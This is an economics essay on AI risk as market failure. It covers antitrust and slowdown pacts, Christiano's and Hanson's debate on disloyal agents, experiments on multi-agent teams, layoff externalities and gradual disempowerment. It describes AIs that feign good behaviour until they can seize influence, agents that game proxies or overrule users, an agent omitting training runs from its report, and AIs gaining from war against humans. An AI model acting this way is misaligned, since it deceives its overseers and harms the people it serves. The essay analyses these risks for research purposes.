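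In the original game, the two firms could each gain 52 by agreeing to be careful. A Coasean bargain should capture this kind of gain, and one might expect the leading developers to reach one because there are only a few of them.

A large obstacle to an agreement to slow down is that each firm has to know whether the others are keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a cheater can then build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This is a real problem because Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models much stronger than their public ones.

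Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous seems to contradict this, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety only once. A team that learns it has a close rival cuts corners, and it can't later reward the rival for restraint, as firms that watch each other over several years can. Tan expects monitoring to help while everyone is far from AGI, but a player that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

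Outside evaluators could make promises easier to check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Amodei's later proposals, which include evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access.

An agreement among today's leading developers also wouldn't bind anyone else. If they stopped completely and the developer of the best open-weight model continued at the same pace, it would catch up in about three months. If they only slowed down, catching up would take longer, but eventually they would have to bring the followers into the agreement or give up their lead.

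Some of those followers are in China, where an American agreement has no force. Governments can bargain, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in both sides' interest. However, a model from RAND, the American research organisation, suggests that states will continue to have reasons to accelerate. Countries that distrust each other also find it harder to accept inspections than companies under the same law do.

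An agreement to slow down may also be illegal for American companies, because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei recognised this in September and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan,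 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers may struggle to prove that there was a deal, because executives can publicly agree with each other without making one.

An ordinary cartel restricts output to raise its members' profits, and its customers pay higher prices. In the two-firm game the firms also profit from slowing down, but the risk to everyone else falls from 10% to 2%, so subscribers may be better off even with worse chatbots. American courts have been reluctant to accept such arguments for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court held that competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

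Companies may still be able to do a lot of joint safety work under existing law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for it than the argument over a waiver suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements on prices or customers. It is less persuasive against a waiver that covers only the exchange of test results and safety methods, but such a waiver wouldn't permit the agreement on pace that the racing firms need.

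The companies can avoid much of the legal risk by asking the government to set the pace. Even the subscribers who are suing don't object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would bind American firms that had never joined an agreement, including the most optimistic ones, but not developers abroad.

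## Whether disloyal AI agents harm anyone but their owners

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. It is disloyal if it acts against the interests of whoever it is supposed to serve. Hanson thinks disloyalty mostly hurts the agent's owner, much as a dishonest manager mostly hurts the shareholders. He defended that view in 2019 against Paul Christiano, who had described how people could gradually lose control of the world to AI without any sudden takeover.

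### Christiano's warning

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano tells the story in two parts. The first starts from the fact that machine learning is good at trying many things and repeating whatever scores highly. This works best for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. For example, an AI could learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing different messages on him. It couldn't learn this way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no quick test gives the answer.

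Firms and governments would therefore give their AIs proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what they want. A company might use profit as a proxy for value to customers, and a police force might count complaints. Over time, the AIs would find ways to improve these measures without achieving the goals behind them, for example by manipulating customers. People would correct the measures at first, but this would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to AIs too. Christiano thinks people might get richer for a while, and might never agree that something had gone wrong. The researcher Ben Garfinkel is less worried about this part. He points out that people have relied on more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and life has kept getting better.

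The second part is about AIs that seek influence for themselves. Such AIs would do well in training, because good results are a way to gain influence. Developers who rewarded good behaviour would favour whichever AIs were best at appearing to behave well. These AIs would stay useful for as long as it benefited them. But society might come to depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed at once, and the AIs might then gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could start a breakdown by causing a few failures that disrupted other systems and made them fail too.

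One reader objected that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore restrain each other. The reader added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that such events don't require much coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time.

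### Hanson's answer from economics

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson answered that economists have a huge literature on disloyal agents, but none that he knew of supports fears of an apocalypse. Agents earn rents and owners get less than they hoped for, but he expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the work done, so if AIs let us do twice as much, we lose about twice as much. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits.

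He added that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are cleverer than any real person, yet the agents' rents in these models are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a kingdom. He thought it "far from obvious" that the child would do worse with cleverer servants.

A small example shows where such rents come from. Suppose a good year earns a firm $1 million and a bad year earns it nothing. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if the manager slacks. Hard work costs the manager $60,000 worth of effort, and the manager's next best offer is an easy job that pays $40,000. An owner who could see the effort would pay $100,000 for hard work.

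An owner who can't see how hard the manager works has to pay by results. With a bonus of B in good years, a hard-working manager expects 0.8B − $60,000, and a slacking one expects 0.4B. Hard work pays only if B is at least $150,000. At that level, the bonus costs the owner $120,000 a year on average. After subtracting $60,000 for the effort, the manager gains $60,000, which is $20,000 more than the next best offer would bring. That $20,000 is the agency rent. If every sum in the example doubles, so does the rent, as Hanson expects.

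Wei Dai wondered why competition between agents wouldn't remove such rents. In this example it can't, because a rival who accepted a smaller bonus would slack off. The rent would disappear if the manager received $130,000 after a good year and paid the owner $20,000 after a bad one, but that requires a manager who has $20,000 to pay.

If results reveal less about effort, the owner may give up on getting the manager to work hard. Suppose a slacking manager still has a 70% chance of a good year. The bonus would have to be $600,000, so the owner does better by paying a flat $40,000 and letting the manager slack. The owner then makes $660,000 on average, compared with $700,000 if effort were visible. The manager earns no rent, but the owner still loses $40,000. The owner can't lose more than the benefit of having a manager in either version, because an owner who expected to would hire nobody.

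### What the models leave out

The manager in the example is perfectly rational and has only two choices, so greater intelligence wouldn't change anything. In real life, a cleverer manager might think of a third choice, such as selling the firm's $5 million factory and disappearing with the money, which a $150,000 bonus wouldn't prevent. An owner who saw the danger could guard against it, but an owner who didn't would lose far more than any agency rent.

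Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on courts that enforce contracts, an owner who knows what the agent could do, and an agent who can't seize the firm. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, made much the same point using historical child monarchs as examples. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. Economists find modest losses because they mostly study places where institutions punish the worst behaviour.

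These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because agents have deposed many adult rulers too. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is between how often children and adults lose their thrones. If the rates are equal, a large gap in ability may not matter much.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later reviewed the economic research for lessons about AI. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so we can't use them to estimate how likely the agent is to take a harmful action the principal didn't foresee. The results depend heavily on the details of each model, which makes it risky to apply them to a new kind of agent.

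They were also sceptical that better models would help much with surprises. If a modeller adds a catastrophic action that the owner doesn't know about, the model leads almost directly to catastrophe, as it did with the factory. Hanson replied that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful even when their conclusions are fairly obvious. He also argued that ordinary working relationships must contain plenty of surprises, and that economists would already have had good reason to model these if they caused a large share of agency problems.

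That reply is fair for human agents, whose abilities are similar to those of the people who hire them, but it is much weaker for AIs that could find many options their owners would never think of. Carlier and Davidson thought that people would quickly stop using AIs if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. But the influence-seeking AIs in Christiano's story honor their agreements until nobody can enforce them, so people have no reason to stop using the AIs before then.

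### Small rents and lost influence

Christiano denied that he was predicting unusually large agency rents. He told Hanson that the outcome he feared wasn't very different from one in which AIs save money and eventually control most capital. Hanson told AI Impacts that he was "kind of baffled", because he had thought agency failure was the whole point. He now thought Christiano was worried about wealth redistribution, which any large social change can cause.

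The essay partly supports both readings. Proxies that stop tracking what people want are an agency problem, but most of the damage comes later, when AIs use the influence they have gained. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who buys a gun with honestly earned wages and shoots the principal, which is a terrible loss but not an agency rent.

Even small rents could grow into a large share of all wealth. If an AI earns no rents, its owner collects whatever it makes, much as slave owners took most of what slaves produced above subsistence. But suppose AIs have kept enough rents to control 1% as much wealth as people own, and they reinvest everything. If their wealth grows by 15% a year and people's by 5%, the AIs would control as much as people do after about 50 years, although people would be almost 12 times as rich as before.

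Most people would care about losing half of their influence over the future, but they would be objecting to the distribution of wealth and power, not to a market failure. The AIs would create an externality if they used their earnings to harm people who never dealt with them. The owner who tolerated a $20,000 rent has little reason to find out what the agent does with the money.

### How AI agents treat the people they work for

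Owners of firms control human managers with bonuses, supervision and the threat of punishment. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on AI agents. AIs don't necessarily care about money or prison, and they may act too fast or too strangely for people to follow. Developers could train an AI to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that a bonus is meant to solve. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a contract gives an AI an incentive only if the AI's behaviour can respond to it.

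Kolt says that the evidence of self-interest in current AI agents is limited, though growing, and that many failures come from incompetence. An agent with no interests of its own can still be disloyal, because nobody can write down everything they want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to resolve customers' support tickets quickly, which closes them without solving anything. An agent may also rely on information that its owner never sees and would have rejected, such as claims on a seller's website.

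Sometimes agents also ignore clear instructions. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studies personal AI agents that know a lot about their users. The agents recommended higher prices to users who seemed wealthier, even when the users asked them not to. This might be a reasonable guess about what rich people like if the user hadn't objected, but an agent that does it after being asked not to is overruling the person it works for. A comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes an earlier experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), which found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' goals in a simple shopping task. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training than GPT-3.5 did, so its behaviour may have reflected loyalty to its developer more than any interest of its own.

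Research cited by Kolt is a more direct challenge to Hanson's claim that smarter agents aren't more troublesome. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave AI agents flawed goals, and the more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed measure and lower on what the designers wanted. An owner who notices this can change the measure, as people have done with most bad proxies so far. But the problem is harder to notice when the agent also writes the report and can leave things out, as GPT-5.6 Sol left out its repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test.

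These experiments show that disloyalty happens, but not how often agents in everyday use act against their users. Owners can check on AI agents in ways they can't check on employees, by recording everything an agent does, reading its intermediate reasoning and testing it extensively. But Kolt warns that the written reasoning may not match what the AI is really doing. Firms are also starting to have AIs supervise other AIs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this recreates the problem, since the supervising AI can't see everything its subordinates know and do.

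Running more copies of a good AI is cheap, so competition might keep rents low. But Hanson himself lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make agency problems worse, and copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human employees. A second copy may therefore be a poor check on the first.

### When other people bear the cost

If a disloyal agent harms only its owner, the harm isn't an externality, because an owner who understands the risk can count the expected loss as part of the agent's price. Even the $40,000 the owner lost in the harder version of the example isn't clearly a market failure, unless someone can suggest an affordable way to observe the manager's effort.

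Owners have less financial reason to notice when an agent harms third parties. Suppose a firm tells its AI to increase profits, and the AI raises them by $3 million through a scheme that costs strangers $5 million. The owner might be horrified to learn how the AI did it, but has no financial reason to ask. Hanson counts on a fall in revenue to warn the owner, but here the firm's accounts improve. An agent that broke into other companies' computers to get more processing power might also do its owner no harm, at least until someone traced the attack. Kolt notes that researchers have already shown that AI agents can hack websites on their own.

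Christiano described a third way the harm could spread. The twelve-year-old monarch may benefit from having cleverer advisers, but not from the king next door having them. To keep up, the child would have to follow advice too complex for a child to understand and give up more and more control. Hanson asked for a concrete model of how both sides could end up worse off. Between companies, much of the effect would work through prices and so wouldn't normally count as a market failure. Between countries with armies, it could be a real externality, because each country that decides to trust its AIs makes it more dangerous for the others not to trust theirs. Carlier and Davidson likewise suggest that a country at war might gain on average by using a risky AI even though humanity as a whole would lose.

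Even if disloyal systems harm no bystanders, the market can also fail when buyers can't tell them from loyal ones. Suppose a loyal system costs $80 a month to provide and is worth $100 to a customer, while a disloyal one costs $30 and is worth $40. If half the systems on sale are loyal and nobody can tell which, customers will pay at most $70, the average value. Providers of loyal systems then drop out, and customers will pay no more than $40 for the systems that remain. Each disloyal system creates a gain of $10 a month, while a loyal one would have created $20 for the buyer and an honest seller to share.

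A milder form of this may already happen. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that customers who buy work from an AI agent see only the result, not the choices behind it. A provider could use a cheaper model, and the customer might never find out. Affordable inspection can solve this. In experiments in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the most capable and expensive model was worth buying only when customers could inspect the work. Inspection could also leave the provider better off, so both sides can lose out without it.

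Checking an AI for hidden disloyalty is much harder than finding out which model did a job. If even the developer can't tell whether a system is loyal, developer and customer are equally ignorant, so this kind of market failure disappears, but the danger remains. In practice, developers usually know more than their customers because they run the tests and decide which results to publish.

A hidden flaw is also worse for society when many firms buy the same system. Each firm can consider what it would lose if its own agents stopped obeying, but it has no reason to consider how much harder recovery would be for everyone else if its agents failed along with thousands of others. That added risk is an externality, and with disloyal AI it could lead to the breakdown that Christiano fears. How bad this would be depends partly on whether the AIs could seize property and keep it.

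Perfectly loyal AI agents would solve the buyer's problem but wouldn't protect anyone else. Kolt argues that an agent that pursues only its user's goals could help criminals, and that even a well-meaning user's agent might achieve those goals at society's expense.

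## Whether many well-behaved systems can cause harm together

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm other people if the owner is a criminal. Bengio and colleagues report that people misuse AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks.

Misuse of this kind is clearly an externality, whether AI advances suddenly or slowly. Suppose an attacker pays $500 to use a model and wipes the files of 50,000 small businesses, costing each of them $200, or $10 million in total. If $10,000 of extra checks would have caught the attacker, skipping them was a market failure. The model's supplier would have had to pay for the checks and lose a customer to prevent damage that fell on others.

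The harm is also spread across many businesses. No single one has enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and most could never find out which model the attacker used. Fraud is slightly different because the stolen money only changes hands, and society loses the effort that goes into stealing it and guarding against theft. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little systematic data on how common or severe such AI-assisted crimes are, so it would be hard to set a tax equal to the damage.

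Hanson can accept all of this, since he already favours liability when an AI hurts outsiders. His many-systems case is harder to defend when every owner is honest and every AI tries to do its job.

### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Two experiments from late 2026 tested what happens when well-meaning AI agents work side by side. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users a resource too small for all of them. In some runs a single agent served everyone, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each.

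In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and some jobs mattered much more than others. In another, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. In a third, four programmers needed their corrections tested and merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result:

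| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |
| Software deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

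Greed explains little of what looks like a common-pool problem. As teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The personal assistants nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without that change. Better software could fix much of this without changing anyone's incentives.

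The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work in total. The interference was an externality because it affected other users, but it may have done more good than harm, like the bakery's noise when quieter mixers cost $700.

The researchers in the experiment also couldn't buy or sell shares of the budget. With tradable shares, someone with an urgent job could have paid someone with a trivial one to wait. Paliskara and colleagues therefore show that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but not that they would do so in a working market.

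Agents can fail together even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, missed cases were fatal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

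Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. More capable models didn't reliably make better teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. But in the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points.

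Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmer agents finished their own parts but were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, noticing harm and fixing it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task.

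Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A hospital that owns all nine agents can do this easily, although it may not bother if its mistakes harm patients but not the hospital itself. Separate companies have no common manager who could give one of their agents that authority.

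Near-identical agents can also get in each other's way by making similar choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a small problem in which groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between two resources to finish eight jobs. Researchers tried a simple fix, giving the agents in some groups different random numbers and the agents in other groups the same one. The total number of requests for the first resource hardly changed, but different numbers produced a better mix of choices within groups, and nine groups out of 24 finished every job.

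### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Firms could also harm each other even when they fully understand the effects of their decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but other firms share the loss in sales when that worker has less to spend.

Each of N identical firms can replace a worker who earns w with an AI that costs c, which saves s = w − c. The worker recovers a fraction η of the lost income, perhaps from another job, and would have spent a fraction λ of the rest on the firms' products. Total sales therefore fall by

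ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Since the firms share sales equally, the one that automates loses only ℓ/N. It also pays to fit the AI into its business, which costs kα for the next job once it has automated a share α of them. The firm keeps automating until

kα = s − ℓ/N

If all the firms decided together, they would count every lost sale and stop earlier, at kα = s − ℓ.

Take one set of the model's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100,000. The AI costs $30,000 and there are seven firms. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the old wage and would have spent half of the missing $70,000 on the firms' products, so each automated job costs the seven firms $35,000 in sales. Only $5,000 of that falls on the firm that automated it. Fitting in the AI costs almost nothing for the easiest job and $100,000 for the hardest:

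| Outcome | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 0% | $0 | 100% |
| Best for the firms together | 35% | +$6,125 | 75.5% |
| What seven competing firms choose | 65% | +$1,625 | 54.5% |
| What a very large number of firms choose | 70% | $0 | 51% |

Seven competing firms automate almost twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. Each firm does best by automating 65% of jobs whatever the others do, so foreseeing the problem doesn't lead any of them to automate less. Better AI can widen the gap. If AI also raises output, each firm automates more to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when they all do it.

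Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated job, equal to the sales that other firms lose when one firm automates that job. In this example, the tax would be $30,000. It reduces the saving from $70,000 to $40,000, and the firms stop automating at 35%.

Most other remedies they consider leave too much automation:

- A universal basic income adds the same amount to sales however many jobs a firm automates, so the firm makes the same choice.
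- A tax on profits takes the same proportion of every possible profit, so the most profitable choice stays the most profitable.
- Severance pay works better, because it makes automation more expensive and gives laid-off workers money to spend. A payment of $20,000 per job would shrink the gap between 65% and 35% from 30 percentage points to about 21.
- Retraining narrows the gap too, and would close it if displaced workers earned as much as before. If they earned more than before, the firms would automate too little.

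Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't close the gap unless the workers recover all their lost spending, because most of the lost sales fall on rivals outside the deal. The firms could bargain with each other, but if only five of the seven joined, those five would still automate 45% of their jobs. Each member would also gain by cheating, and its partners couldn't easily see how much it had automated.

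Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas overstate their case when they conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, and that even costless negotiation would fail. A court-enforceable contract among all seven firms would solve the problem, and Coase counted the cost of checking that people keep an agreement as a transaction cost. Their better argument is that such a contract would be very hard to write and monitor.

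### Whether the lost sales are more than a price effect

The rival firms lose money because prices fall. In the basic model, an AI produces as much as the worker it replaces, so total output doesn't change, and the price drops until customers buy all of it. If the seven firms had 100 jobs each, going from 35% automation to 65% would cut their revenue by $7.35 million, and their customers would pay that much less for the same goods.

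That is a pecuniary externality, like the old bakery's loss to its cheaper rival. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss, meaning a loss with no matching gain for anyone else, but they add up profits and wages and leave out what customers save. When they discuss more productive AI, they acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit of lower prices.

A price effect can still be part of a market failure if markets have frictions, and this model has a large one. Firms pay $100,000 for workers who could earn only $30,000 elsewhere. If the $30,000 comes from a new job and free time is worth nothing, automating the easiest job replaces $30,000 worth of labour with $30,000 worth of AI. The firm saves $70,000, but society gains nothing. Automating any harder job is a net loss to society. This waste comes from a wage stuck too high, and a monopolist would cause it too.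 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages would narrow their gap without closing it.

The gap would narrow only a little if the owners spent some of their profits on the firms' products. The basic model assumes that they spend none. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate about 61% of the jobs instead of 65%, while the best level for the firms together would still be 35%.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects more broadly to layoff-spiral arguments in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He was answering a Citrini Research scenario in which companies cut staff, spending falls and a recession follows. Albrecht says the scenario ignores what happens to demand when the services those workers provided become much cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do let prices fall, so his objection applies less to them than to anyone who treats the firms' lost revenue as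 a loss to society. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which other sources of demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of AI's profits people spend.

Lower prices give less protection in Banerjee and Wang (2026). *The Reverse Big Push* models a region where law offices, design studios and similar firms either keep teams of specialists who work with AI or replace much of each team with AI they pay for by the job. The teams' wages support other local firms, while the AI fees go to a supplier outside the region. Quality-adjusted prices stay the same, and firms charge more than an extra job costs them, so each lost sale lowers a firm's profit.

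Under some conditions the region can settle into either pattern. If every firm keeps its team, local spending is high enough to pay for all the teams. If every firm automates, no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone, even though they would all earn more if they rebuilt together. This resembles the stag hunt between AI developers more than the prisoner's dilemma, and it needs a milder remedy. Banerjee and Wang propose charging automated firms and giving the money to firms with teams until the teams are back. But part of the region's loss is the AI supplier's gain, so the case for a market failure is stronger for the region than for the world.

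The harm in both models is economic, not existential. At worst, people lose jobs and income and firms lose profits, and governments have time to respond. It isn't clear that this has begun. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

### Companies that stop serving people

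The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a much worse outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start using AI to help their managers. Those that let it make more of the decisions move faster, and the others fall behind. Within a few years the leading companies in mining, construction and manufacturing have almost no human staff and trade mostly with each other. Critch calls this network the "production web".

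At first people love how extremely cheap goods become. The low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case against the companies. Countries that regulate them strictly fall behind countries that don't. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines still serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

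Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks keep up with the machines for longer. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if someone wanders off or a different person takes the lead. Stopping one company would therefore achieve little, because competition would push another into its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends looking at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, rather than at what particular firms do.

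Paul Christiano replied that coordination can't be the whole problem, because there must be some other problem that people need to coordinate to solve. In Critch's story, that problem is AI that doesn't do what its owners want. A loyal company could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, so Christiano asked at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. He thought the disaster would basically go away if each AI reliably served its own principal. The shareholders in the story also lose out from their mistake, since they end up unable to collect any profits.

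Critch partly agreed. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want, and thought solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. But he expected companies to deploy an AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors, which is a much lower standard than being safe for a whole economy to depend on.

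Christiano is right about the part where boards lose control, but companies that stay loyal to their shareholders could still make the air unbreathable. Suppose a factory earns $1 million a year and causes $8 million of damage, spread evenly over everyone on Earth. Each person loses a tenth of a cent. A loyal AI manager would keep the factory running, because its shareholders gain far more than they lose. If enough factories did the same, all the shareholders could suffocate, even though each company had acted in its own shareholders' interests.

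This harm is ordinary pollution on an enormous scale, so the traditional remedies should work as long as governments can still enforce them. Christiano expects coordination among reasonably well-aligned AIs to be much like coordination among people, but Critch thinks AI creates a different kind of coordination problem. If Christiano is right, loyal AIs could also help their owners negotiate and enforce environmental agreements. Critch describes a version in which governments try to regulate but fail because countries compete for investment, as they already do.

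The companies impose a real externality if they poison the farmland, but if they buy it, food becomes more expensive and people with nothing to sell may starve. That harm comes entirely through prices, and the outcome may be efficient, like starvation in Hammond's example. The remedy would be to give the poor money or land.

### Governments that no longer need workers

Poor people need political influence to get that kind of help, and AI could weaken it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, businesses and culture respond to people's wishes partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government funded by taxes needs its people to prosper. If AI does the work, these institutions could keep operating but gradually stop serving human interests. This could happen without any sudden advance in AI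 or any hostile system, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe.

The argument combines several effects that economists would treat separately. Lower wages are a price effect, and a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI is redistribution. Neither is a market failure in standard theory, although both could ruin many lives.

Lost political influence is closer to an externality. Suppose each employer who automates a job makes the government slightly less dependent on its citizens. The employer has no reason to consider this effect, nobody can buy insurance against it, and it harms even people who never worked for the firm. But influence is partly relative, so owners and officials may gain what workers lose. To show a market failure, one needs a loss that isn't someone else's gain, such as a government that becomes corrupt because nobody can restrain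 it, or institutions that no longer serve any human.

The second possibility is existential, but less certain. If AIs stay loyal, people still direct them, so power might end up with very few people rather than with the AIs. That could be a permanent disaster for everyone else. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners lost it too, either because their AIs gradually stopped being loyal or because competition forced the owners to hand over decisions they would rather have kept. In that last case, all the owners might prefer a slower pace, but none could slow down alone without falling behind. That would be a market failure even by a strict definition.

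Retired people are a partial counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They mostly don't work, yet democratic governments spend a lot on them because they vote. But those countries still need younger people to work, and nobody has seen how elections would constrain a government that needs neither workers nor soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different part of such theories, the assumption that AI will progress without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt, though it wouldn't help much if existing systems could already replace most workers.

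The danger would be hard to notice because it has no single culprit or moment of crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which AI takes over most paid jobs and people can no longer afford to survive. Making each system safer would do little to prevent this, so much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. Wide ownership of AI companies could help with both, because shareholders would have an income and some influence without working, as long as courts and governments still recognised their shares.

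## Whether property rights would hold

Shares in AI companies could support people who no longer work, but only as long as someone makes the companies pay their shareholders. Today judges, clerks and police officers do that, backed by an army. If AI systems take over most of these jobs too, owners will depend for protection on the same kind of systems that might want their property. Hanson's premise that AIs must buy what they want assumes that this protection lasts.

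In Hanson's scenario, people become something like retirees. They lose their jobs to AIs but keep their land, stocks and bonds, and the economy grows so fast that owning even a small fraction of it makes them rich. He expects AIs to leave them alone for much the same reasons that younger people don't rob today's retirees.

One reason property rights might hold is that war destroys resources. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side would end up with 40% of today's total on average, so a side that already owned half would do better to keep the peace. But if the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 5%, they would end up with 95% of today's total, so they would gain from war if people owned more than 5%. Retirees would therefore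 be safest when they had little worth taking, and even that protection would shrink as AIs got better at fighting without destroying resources.

### The fear of being next

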